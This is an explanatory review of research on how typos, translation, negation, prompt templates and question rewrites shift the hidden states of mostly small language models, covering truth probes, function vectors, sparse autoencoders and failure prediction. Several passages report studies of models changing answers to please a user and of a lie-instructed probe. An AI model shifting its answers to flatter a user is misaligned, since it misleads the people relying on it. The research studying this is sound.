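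The 70B model's higher original AUC can't explain its slope, because its AUC could fall only slightly further than those of the smaller models. The original AUC was 0.94 for Llama 3B, 0.96 for 8B and 0.98 for 70B. The starting point matters more for Llama 3.2 1B, which the researchers left out of the size comparison because its AUC was only 0.59. That figure probably comes from P(True), whose slope for this model is nearly flat. With the non-linear probe, the 1B model's slope is steeper than those of the 3B and 8B models, so leaving it out makes the effect of size look more regular than it is.

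The scale of the horizontal axis is a more serious problem, because perplexity is calculated from each model's own predictions. Suppose the same typos lower the AUC from 0.95 to 0.75 in two models, while perplexity rises from 20 to 80 in the weaker model and from 10 to 30 in the stronger one. The AUC then falls by 0.0033 per unit of perplexity in the weaker model and by 0.01 in the stronger one, so the stronger model appears three times as fragile even though both lost 0.20.

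Standardising the slopes should remove this difference, and Haller and colleagues call them standardised. But a fully standardised slope with one predictor is

$$\beta = b\,\frac{s_x}{s_y} = r,$$

where $b$ is the ordinary slope, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of perplexity and AUC, and $r$ is their correlation. A correlation can't go below −1, yet the 70B model's slope is −1.53 on True-False and −5.30 on MMLU. The researchers must have used some other scale, for which they give no formula. Full standardisation wouldn't measure robustness either. A model whose AUC slipped from 0.98 to 0.97 in a perfectly straight line would get −1, the worst possible score.

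The results for individual MMLU subjects also suggest that the range of perplexity affects the slope. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope averages −1.15 across the eight subjects with an original perplexity below 7, and −0.41 across the nine subjects above 16. Haller and colleagues find it surprising that subjects with more familiar text aren't more robust. If perplexity rises by fewer units in those subjects, the same loss of AUC would produce a steeper slope, which would explain at least part of the pattern. Text length may matter too. World history questions average 238 words and have a slope of −2.04, while sociology questions average 22 words and have a slope of −0.57.

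The choice of layers also puts the 70B model at a disadvantage. For all but the 1B model, the researchers tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from the end and the last, and kept the one that worked best on the original statements. These layers span the second half of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. But the 70B model has 80 layers, so they skipped everything between layer 28 and roughly layer 72. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose layer 33, within that gap, for a later 70B Llama model because probes at that layer transferred best between kinds of statement.

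Gemma 3 4B's flat slopes may have a cause other than robustness. Its linear probe has a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. A perfectly robust model would produce this result, but so would a probe that never learned to separate the statements, or a model whose perplexity rises enormously with every typo. The tables list the slopes but not the initial AUCs, so they don't show which explanation is right. Comparing how much AUC each model loses under the same alteration, such as five typos per statement, would avoid most of these problems.

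### Translation and negation

Translation lowered separability in Llama 3.1 8B more than the other alterations did, without measurably raising perplexity. This doesn't fit the simple account that separability falls as text becomes less predictable.

The model may have learned many of the facts only from English text. The translations could also be a cause, since translation software can change a name or blur the difference between a true statement and a false one. A third possible cause is the layer, which Haller and colleagues chose using the English statements and kept for the translations. Testing every layer again in French would show whether the information was missing or only stronger in another layer.

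Negation had almost no effect on either probe for Llama 3.1 8B. Using the model's hidden states, the probes separated true statements such as "Paris is not in Australia" from false ones such as "Paris is not in France" about as well as they separated the affirmative versions. P(True), which measures the model's stated judgement, did worse on negated statements.

### Whether one probe works for every statement

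Truth probes became popular because they seemed to carry over from one set of statements to another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reviews this work. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2024 that true and false statements differ along a direction that holds across topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained by Azaria and Mitchell fail on negated versions of the same statements. Azizian and colleagues argued in 2025 that the directions for different tasks are orthogonal.

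When probes failed to transfer to negated statements, Haller and colleagues found that new probes worked well, so a failed transfer doesn't mean the information is gone. Poulis and colleagues examined the failure further by training probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

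A model with three coordinates can reproduce this. Let $m$ be 1 if the city and the country match and −1 if they don't, and let $n$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A statement is true when $mn = 1$. If early layers contain only $m$ and $n$, a probe trained on affirmative statements learns to read $m$, because $m$ matches the truth in those statements. In negated statements $m$ is the opposite of the truth, so the probe's AUC drops to 0. A probe trained on negated statements would learn the opposite sign and separate them perfectly. Once a later layer computes $mn$ as a separate coordinate, one probe can classify both kinds of statement.

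At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a statement is negated accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse was dominant. Someone who examined only layer 7 would conclude that the model has no general truth direction.

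### How an instruction changes the truth direction

Poulis and colleagues also presented each statement either alone or after a question such as "Is the following correct?", and trained a probe under each template. For simple statements about cities, the two probes were almost perpendicular. The templates end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, but a control with the same final token gave similar results in the relevant layers.

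By contrast, probes trained under differently worded questions pointed in very similar directions. The wordings included a request for "TRUE or FALSE" and a question about whether the model could evaluate the statement's truthfulness. Adding a question therefore changed the truth direction far more than rewording it did.

Low similarity between probes doesn't always mean poor transfer. The probe for bare statements often worked after the question was added, but its AUC dropped sharply at particular layers for simple and negated statements. It dropped more consistently for statements that require counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany. The drops were smaller for arithmetic.

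Adding a question such as "Is the following correct?" also helped probes transfer between tasks. Without a question, a layer 25 probe trained on sums with two operations generalised weakly to statements about cities, but with one, its average AUC on them was 0.96. One explanation is that the question makes the model judge correctness in the same way for both kinds of statement. It didn't help with every task, though. With "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained and tested on sums with three operations had an AUC of only 0.59.

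These figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, though Poulis and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so the results don't show whether a change in direction affects those answers.

### A possible reconciliation

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute are partly right, because a model contains some truth directions that work for nearly all statements and others that work for only one kind. A probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for true statements of every kind and −1 for false ones. A second coordinate is 2 for true statements about geography and −2 for false ones, but is 5 or −5 at random for statements about fiction. A probe trained on geography might give the coordinates weights of 1 and 2, and its AUC on fiction would then be only 0.75.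 A probe trained on both kinds would give the second coordinate no weight and have an AUC of 1.

Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which is well above the small range, but they repeated key tests on models from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) generally worked on the others. They failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets worked on each of them, which supports the idea of a shared direction that single-dataset probes miss. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this. Of the probe types it tested on 16 models, only one was accurate, transferable and able to influence the models' answers.

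In an experiment similar to a change of prompt template, Ying and colleagues placed the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements, and labeled the true ones as lies because they violated the instruction. A probe trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its sign would give about 0.72, so the model's internal states under the dishonest instruction still held a good deal of information about whether statements were actually true.

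They also offer a better way to compare two probes than ordinary cosine similarity, which gives equal weight to coordinates that hardly vary. If $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$ are the probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test states, the weighted version is

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}}.$$

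Two probes can rank statements almost identically even when the ordinary cosine between their weights is strongly negative. For example, probes with weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have a cosine of −0.8. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, weighting the cosine by variance gives 99.91/100.09, or 0.998. In the 70B model, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

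The probes of Poulis and colleagues may therefore have more in common than their nearly perpendicular directions suggest. The drops in AUC at some layers are stronger evidence of a real change.

Later training can also move truth directions. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUC of 0.74 on answers changed to please a user in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.59 in the instruction-tuned version. A probe tested on a base model may therefore not work on the version that people use.

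### How to extract a function vector

A prompt also has to tell the model what to do. The solved examples "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago" and the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" set the same task in different words. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two prompts engage the same parts of a model.

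They looked at attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. A function vector combines the outputs of the few heads that do most to set the task. The procedure, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, works as follows:

1. Write many prompts with solved examples of one task and keep those that the model answers correctly. Record every head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.

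2. Make uninformative versions by shuffling the answers in the examples, such as "Japan: Santiago, Chile: Paris". The format stays the same, but the examples no longer match countries to their capitals.

3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If "Cairo" goes from 0.05 to 0.12 for Egypt, the head scores 0.07. Repeat this for all heads and many prompts, and average the scores across tasks.

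4. Take the 20 heads with the highest scores and add up their averages for the task from step 1. The sum is the task's function vector.

5. Add this vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers, in a new prompt with shuffled examples or none at all. If the model now performs the task, the vector contains enough information to set it.

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions. They had a large Llama model write instructions for about 50 simple tasks and used the five that worked best for each task. The uninformative versions were random tokens, passages of ordinary text and instructions for other tasks.

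### Examples and instructions use mostly different heads

In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%. They helped Llama 3.2 1B less than the larger models. The researchers had left out tasks on which a model rarely answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the smaller gain.

The top 20 attention heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after instruction tuning. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average ($20 \times 20 / 1024 \approx 0.4$ in the 8B model), so the overlap is much larger than chance, but most of the important heads still differ.

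Even the shared heads didn't always produce the same output. Their outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples. As with the truth probes, rewording an instruction changed the internal state less than switching to a different kind of prompt.

The two sets of heads also aren't interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to record their outputs. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less when they used instructions to choose the heads and examples to record the outputs. Adding both an example vector and an instruction vector generally worked better than adding either alone. This suggests that the two vectors carry different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention.

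The difference between the heads may also come partly from the method. A prompt with shuffled examples still shows that the answers are capital cities, while random text doesn't. A head that only makes the model answer with a city could therefore score well in the instruction test and poorly in the example test. With the limit of 20 heads, a small difference in score can also decide whether a head counts as shared. The researchers used one prompt template and ran each condition once, so their results don't show how much the heads would change if only the formatting of the examples changed.

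Instruction vectors depend strongly on the training that follows pretraining. In OLMo 2 7B, they became more effective after training on sample responses and again after training on human preferences, while a final stage of reinforcement learning added little. Vectors derived from solved examples were already effective in the base model, which may help explain why base models often handle solved examples better than instructions.

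*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from various tokens and found that they worked almost only when taken from the colon just before an answer. A template that replaces this colon changes the token where the task representation forms. The method also failed to set tasks in Gemma 3 models, so it doesn't capture how every model represents a task.

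### The same relation in another format

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented the same examples of seven relations, such as a word and its opposite, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. Two of the four models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are small. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from different formats, such as open and multiple-choice questions.

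The researchers then looked for heads that respond to the relation whatever the format. For each head, they compared its outputs for all pairs of 1,050 prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when the prompts shared a relation. They found such heads, but most were different from the ones that set the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 of each kind had one head in common, but the top 100 shared 28, about three times as many as expected by chance.

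Opiełka and colleagues also added up the outputs of these more stable heads to form "concept vectors". In one example, they had Llama 3.1 70B continue from "salty" while they added vectors for opposites. A function vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French questions instead made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice questions did the same for an opening bracket. The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. Function vectors rarely produced French in the smaller models, so the French result may not apply to them.

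### A prompt change as a series of geometric steps

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* compares a model's whole hidden states when it reads the same texts under two prompts. It looks for a mathematical map that turns the states for the first prompt into those for the second, starting with the simplest map and allowing more freedom at each step. The errors in this table are invented.

| Map | What it can do to the states | Error left | Extra share explained |
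|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100 | – |
| Shift | Add the same vector to all of them | 60 | 40% |
| Rotation and scaling | Also rotate, reflect or resize the whole arrangement | 52 | 8% |
| Axis scaling | Also stretch each axis by a different factor | 50 | 2% |
| Affine map | Also mix the coordinates in any linear way | 38 | 12% |
| Non-linear map | Also bend the arrangement | 36 | 2% |

The share of the change explained after step $k$ is $(E_0 - E_k)/E_0$, where $E_0$ is the squared error without a map and $E_k$ is the squared error after step $k$. The researchers measured these errors on texts they hadn't used to fit the maps. In the example, 36% of the change remains unexplained because it varies between texts in ways that no single map captured.

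In the real results, too, the constant shift explained the most, followed by the affine step and then by rotation and scaling. The three text models had 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. The oldest and smallest, OPT-2.7B, relied less on shifts in its early layers than Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B did. It is also the only one without instruction tuning, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

To test whether the maps affect answers, the researchers replaced the last token's state at one layer with the mapped state and let the model continue. In one example with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which processes images as well as text, the first prompt asked for the capital of France and the second asked how many people were in the picture. With only the shift, the model stopped answering "Paris" but tended to say "two" whatever the picture showed. With rotation and scaling, it gave the right kind of answer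 for individual pictures, such as "five" or "four". The shift worked better when the first prompt asked whether there were people in the picture. The model then gave different counts for different pictures, although it still answered "no" instead of "zero" for some. The first prompt may already have led the model to encode the people in the picture.

In Llama 3 8B, maps from a topic prompt to paraphrases of an emotion prompt also worked for the original emotion prompt, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, this held mainly in the deeper layers. The maps transferred less well to new texts. A map fitted to emotional stories explained much less when the researchers applied it to passages in different writing styles.

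The paraphrase test can miss changes in individual stories. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for two stories under the topic prompt and 10 for both under the original emotion prompt. A paraphrase of the emotion prompt gives 13 for one story and 7 for the other. The best single shift from the topic prompt to the paraphrase is 10, which perfectly predicts the states under the original emotion prompt, even though the paraphrase moved each story by 3. The result therefore shows that rewording hardly changes the prompt's average effect. Testing whether it changes the state for a particular story would require comparing that story's states under the two wordings.

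## When an internal change produces a wrong answer

Whether a change in a hidden state leads to a wrong answer depends on the size and direction of the change and on how strongly the model favoured the right answer. In small models, typos reduce accuracy and make the hidden states more unusual, but it isn't clear whether the unusual states cause the errors. The most detailed study of cause and effect tested two models with about 30 billion parameters, well above the small range.

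The size of an internal change is a poor guide to its effect on the output, partly because a model's sensitivity is uneven. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes regions of hidden states within which small changes barely affect the output, though changes of the same size at the boundary between two regions affect it strongly. The regions were more clearly defined in larger models and after more training, so the pattern may be weaker in the smallest models.

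### How a sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, and most of them have no clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes the state as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. Researchers call these directions features, and some of them correspond to a recognisable concept. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state for one token, the autoencoder computes

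$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{z}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ contains one strength for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The columns of $D$ are the features' directions, each with length 1, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstructed state. Training adjusts $W$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $D$ to reduce

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - D\mathbf{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

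The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which leaves most of them at 0. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates and the autoencoder has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. It can describe the state $(3, 4)$ with strengths 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with strength 5 on the third alone. The second description has the lower penalty, because its total strength is 5 rather than 7. If a typo moves the state to $(3, 5)$, the exact description with the lowest penalty keeps strength 5 on the third feature and adds strength 1 on the second. Two features are now active instead of one, although the state has moved only slightly.

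An autoencoder also makes it easy to compare switching a feature off with doubling its strength, two changes that move the model's state equally far in opposite directions. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Lindsey found that switching a feature off affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling it.

Gurnee replaced a state with its reconstruction and found that this changed the next-token probabilities more than moving the state equally far in a random direction. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the effect no longer looked abnormally large when compared with better-chosen directions. Many random directions may do very little, so an intervention can look special merely because it has more effect than they do.

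### Typos and the number of active features

In *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study typos. They first trained a 25-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. These stories should contain no typos, so any typo is out of distribution for this model. Each typo swaps two letters, replaces one with a neighbour on the keyboard or changes capitals. Because the model reads one character at a time, these typos don't change the number of tokens.

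With a typo in every word, a story activated nearly 30% more distinct features at layer 6 than the clean version. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. Suresh and colleagues averaged the results over 50 stories and 50 random placements of the typos, and the results varied very little between placements.

They describe the extra features as spurious concepts, but the count alone doesn't show that they are spurious. Suppose the word "dog" occurs twice in a story and activates the same 20 features each time. If the second "dog" becomes "dgo" and five of its features are replaced by new ones, each word still activates 20 features, but the story now activates 25 distinct ones. Some of the new features may also describe the text correctly, for instance by responding to a capital letter in the middle of a word.

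The researchers then inserted typos into MMLU questions but left the instructions and solved examples unchanged. They repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to avoid questions that models may have seen in training. The table gives accuracy in percent; a dash means the paper gives no exact figure. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of the two GPT models.

| Benchmark | Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words | Typos in 75% of words |
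|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 51.0 | – |
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 74.9 | 68.8 |
| MMLU | GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3 | 86.5 | – |
| MMLU-CF | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7 | – | 46.3 |
| MMLU-CF | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | – | 59.5 |

GPT-5-thinking-nano lost almost 5 points even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos.

Llama's loss of nearly 16 points on MMLU is surprisingly large for so few typos. If the software picks each word with a probability of 5%, a 22-word question has a 32% chance of containing no typos. More than half of GPT-4o mini's total drop also came at the lowest typo rate. On MMLU-CF, by contrast, typos in 75% of words lowered Llama's score by only 7.4 points.

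Memorisation could explain part of this. A model that has seen an MMLU question in training may recall the answer only when the wording matches exactly, and one typo can prevent that. The clean and altered prompts may also have differed in something besides the typos, such as line breaks. Running the clean questions through the same software with the typo rate set to zero would test this.

### Whether extra tokens explain the extra features

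Suresh and colleagues used a public autoencoder with 65,536 features to count features at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The count rose with the typo rate, by up to 10.2% on MMLU-CF. But unlike the character-based model, Llama may need more tokens for a misspelt word than for the correct one.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", which is normally one token. Swapping two letters produces "develpoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". Such typos split words into two to five tokens. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports that the token count after adding typos grows in proportion to the original length, slightly more steeply for swapped letters than for other errors.

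Suppose a question has 100 single-token words, and typos split 75 of them into three tokens each, lengthening the question to 250 tokens. If the researchers counted distinct features over the whole question, as they did for the stories, the extra tokens give more features a chance to appear, which could account for all of a 10% rise in the count.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) controls for token count by comparing the misspelt "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", with the correctly spelt "young", divided into "y" and "oung". Suresh and colleagues describe no such control for Llama. Counting only the features at the last token would also remove the direct effect of length.

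The split still causes part of the harm from typos. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, observes that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. The control with "y" and "oung" would show how much of the damage comes from the split rather than the wrong letters.

### An energy score for unfamiliar text

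Suresh and colleagues also combined the autoencoder's reconstruction error and its active features into an "energy score":

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - D\mathbf{z} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

where $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active there. A feature with strength 2 adds 9.2 to the score if it is normally active 1% of the time, 4.4 if it is active 10% of the time and nothing if it is active half the time. A high score therefore means that the state is hard to reconstruct, activates rare features or does both.

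In the model trained on stories, the average score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 when half the words had typos. Correctly spelt Shakespeare scored 600.4. The score thus rises with unfamiliar style as well as with errors, and it can't be used to tell the two apart. Its AUC for separating clean stories from those with typos in 20% of words was 0.815, compared with 0.762 for an established measure, the Mahalanobis distance from the training data.

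For Llama, the average score of the same kind of stories rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos. This is better evidence of a change than the feature count, because a longer text doesn't automatically raise an average. The average still includes the effect of splitting words into rare fragments.

The researchers then tested whether the score could help choose training data. They sorted stories with typos into ten equal groups by score and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small model on each group. The loss ignored the misspelt positions, so the model learned to read typos without learning to write them. On new stories with typos, the copies trained on groups above the 70th percentile had a loss more than 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest-scoring group. The copy trained on the highest-scoring group also matched the lowest group's result in two-thirds as many steps.

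Comparing the highest group with the lowest overstates the method's practical benefit, because the usual alternative is a random selection. In the run with typos in 80% of words, the highest group's loss was 97.1% of the lowest group's, while the average across all ten groups was 97.8%. Choosing the highest-scoring stories therefore reduced loss by less than 1% compared with the average. The gains in Llama were "fairly minimal", which Suresh and colleagues attribute to the many typos that were probably in its pre-training data.

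They obtained a larger effect by training Llama to bring its features closer to those for clean text. Llama answered questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. They used LoRA in the layers before layer 19 to move the features for each faulty transcript towards the average for clean passages. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the faulty transcripts and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean passages, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the improvement must come from something other than better handling of transcription errors, perhaps a change in how the model words its answers.

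### Which edits change which features

A count doesn't show which features change, or whether the same ones change each time. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Mei and Ma examined this with 27 public autoencoders for eight models, including GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama 3.1. They altered 1,000 prompts in six ways. Four added context, such as an irrelevant sentence, or wrapped the request in a different format, and two made local edits to punctuation or words. They always compared features at the same token of the original request, which avoids the problem of extra tokens.

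For each prompt and type of change, Mei and Ma selected features that changed strongly and in the same direction under at least four of five versions. Context and wrappers produced larger recurring changes than local edits in all 27 autoencoders. The difference was 0.87 on a scale where each autoencoder's average over the six types is 1. The selected features moved in the expected direction in 95% of tests with new versions. Features picked at random from the same pool of strongly changing features did so in 76%.

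This fits the finding that adding a question moves Llama's truth direction more than rewording that question does. It doesn't show that context matters more per changed word, since an irrelevant sentence changes more of the prompt than a comma does.

Mei and Ma then measured when such changes produce an error in a linear probe that classifies requests as harmful or harmless from the features. Each feature's effect on the score is its change multiplied by the probe's weight for it. Suppose the score starts 2 points on the correct side of the threshold. One feature increases by 10 and has a weight of −0.05, so it lowers the score by 0.5. Another increases by 1 and has a weight of −2, so it lowers the score by 2. The score ends 0.5 points on the wrong side, mainly because of the smaller change.

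The probes read Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small models. The size of the feature changes was only weakly related to how far the score moved towards an error. The score's original distance from the threshold predicted repeated errors with an AUC of 0.863 in Gemma and 0.901 in Llama. Subtracting the signed effects of about 20 selected features raised the AUC to 0.935 and 0.958. Mei and Ma measured those effects on some versions of a prompt and the errors on others, so the prediction isn't circular, but it requires the correct label. It also covers only the probes' errors, since the models themselves didn't have to answer anything.

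### Predicting wrong answers in two larger models

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (October 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues studied answers that Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B produced themselves. These aren't small models, so the results can only suggest what to look for in smaller ones.

They took 500 MMLU questions and six published rewrites of each. One kind of rewrite adds a distracting statement, for instance, and another turns "Darwin proposed the theory" into "It was Darwin who proposed the theory". They kept the questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording and counted a failure when it answered a rewrite wrongly. Three quantities served to predict failures:

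- The answer margin is the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its highest score for a wrong one, in the original wording. If the four letters score 5, 3, 1 and 0, the margin is 2.
- The initial displacement is the distance between the last token's hidden states for the original and the rewrite at a chosen layer.
- The growth is the same distance at a slightly later layer, divided by the initial displacement.

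The table shows the AUC for predicting failures. Each test covered questions and a kind of rewrite that were not used to fit the predictor.

| Model | Failures | Layers compared | Margin alone | All three quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 193 of 2,394 rewrites | 52 and 54 of 64 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 185 of 2,568 rewrites | 38 and 45 of 60 | 0.787 | 0.910 |

Much of the predictive power comes from the margin, which Hu and colleagues measured before any rewriting. Displacement alone was no better than guessing halfway through Qwen's layers (AUC 0.46) and became informative only in later layers. At layer 54, part of the displacement may already be the switch to another answer, so a high AUC there doesn't necessarily explain why the answer changed.

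Displacement and growth are related to failure, and not only because some questions are harder. For 92 questions, Qwen failed on some rewrites and succeeded on others. Across pairs of one failed and one successful rewrite of the same question, the failed rewrite had the larger displacement 68% of the time and the larger growth 78% of the time.

The researchers chose the layers using the same MMLU questions, which probably makes the AUCs somewhat too high. On new rewrites of ReClor, a test of logical reading, the predictor for Qwen had an AUC of 0.926, below the 0.956 of the margin alone. It also predicted an average failure rate of 10%, but the real rate was 2.5%. A version that used the later displacement instead of the growth had an AUC of 0.978, but Hu and colleagues devised it after seeing the first result, and the test contained only 15 failures.

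Some MMLU rewrites may have changed the question. An AI system checked some of the rewrites and rejected every example it saw from three of the six kinds. The predictor worked equally well on the accepted rewrites, with an AUC of 0.953, so faulty rewrites probably don't explain its success.

### Two displacements of the same length

Displacement and growth say how far the hidden states have moved apart, but leave out the direction. Suppose a rewrite displaces the state by $(1, 0)$ at the first layer. By the second layer, the displacement could have become either $(0.8, 0.9)$ or $(0.8, -0.9)$. Both have the length

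$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.20,$$

so the initial displacement and the growth are the same in the two cases. Now let the answer margin change by 0.2 for each unit of the first coordinate and by 1 for each unit of the second. The two changes in the margin are

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.9 = 1.06 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 0.8 - 1 \times 0.9 = -0.74.$$

If the margin starts at 0.5, it rises to 1.56 in the first case and falls to −0.24 in the second, so the model answers incorrectly in the second case.

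Hu and colleagues prove the general point by splitting the later displacement into a part along the original direction (0.8 in the example) and a perpendicular part (0.9 or −0.9). Reversing the perpendicular part leaves every length unchanged but can reverse its effect on the answer. The proof shows that this is possible but doesn't show that it happens in a real model.

To test this in Qwen, the researchers swapped the sideways directions of a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question at layer 54, keeping the lengths fixed. With the direction from the successful rewrite, 33 of 44 failed rewrites (75%) produced the right answer. Random sideways directions fixed about 39%, presumably because almost any change away from the harmful direction helps. In the reverse test, 34% of successful rewrites failed when given the direction from a failed one, compared with about 1% for random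 directions. The direction clearly matters, but these 44 questions aren't a representative sample, because each needed both a failed and a successful rewrite.

### Repairing failed answers

Hu and colleagues also tried to find a part of Qwen that carries the harmful change. While Qwen processed the rewrite, they replaced only what layer 54's attention heads contribute to the last token's state with what they contribute under the original wording. The remaining layers then ran as usual.

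They first tested this kind of repair on all rewrites, including those that had not caused an error, and found no clear average benefit. The researchers then looked at the failures separately, revised their rule for choosing a component, and finalized it before testing 250 new ReClor questions. The replacement repaired 13 of 27 failures. None of the 108 random changes of the same length, four for each failure, repaired an error. Across all rewrites of the new questions, the replacement again had no clear average benefit. Some rewrites make the right answer more likely, and restoring the original contribution removes that advantage.

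The 13 against 0 comparison with random directions is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions may have little effect. A replacement could also work only because the contribution from the original wording pushes the model towards the letter of the correct answer, such as B, regardless of the question.

The researchers tested this by presenting each question with its options in four orders. They kept only the questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders under the original wording. The replacement from the same question repaired 16 of 37 failures. Changes taken from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 in 148 attempts, and random changes again repaired none. The letter therefore explains some of the effect but probably not most of it.

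The test also showed that when a rewrite fails, it usually fails only with a particular order of the options. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in exactly one, three in two, one in three and none in all four.

The wording still seems to matter somewhat. The 37 failures occurred in 2,152 combinations of rewrite and order, a rate of 1.7%. Random failures would produce, on average, about one case in which the same rewrite failed in a given pair of orders, but there were six.

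This kind of repair requires the hidden states from a wording that the model answers correctly. A developer who already has that wording can use it directly, so the method helps explain errors but can't prevent them in a working product.

### What a small-model replication needs

A replication could use models such as Qwen3-4B or Gemma 4 E4B, but lucky guesses would be a bigger problem. If a model knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, more than a quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. These guesses will often have small margins and change under any rewording, which would make the margin look like an excellent predictor of which answers change. Keeping only questions that the model answers correctly in all four option orders removes nearly all of them, since four independent guesses would all be correct only 1 time in 256.

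The test also needs enough failures. Hu and colleagues set a minimum of 20 failed questions for each kind of rewrite, but their 27 repair cases included only 6 to 11 of each kind. At the lowest failure rate of these kinds, 3.2%, getting 20 failures takes about 620 questions that the model answers correctly before the rewrite. Small models may fail more often, but they also answer fewer of the original questions correctly.

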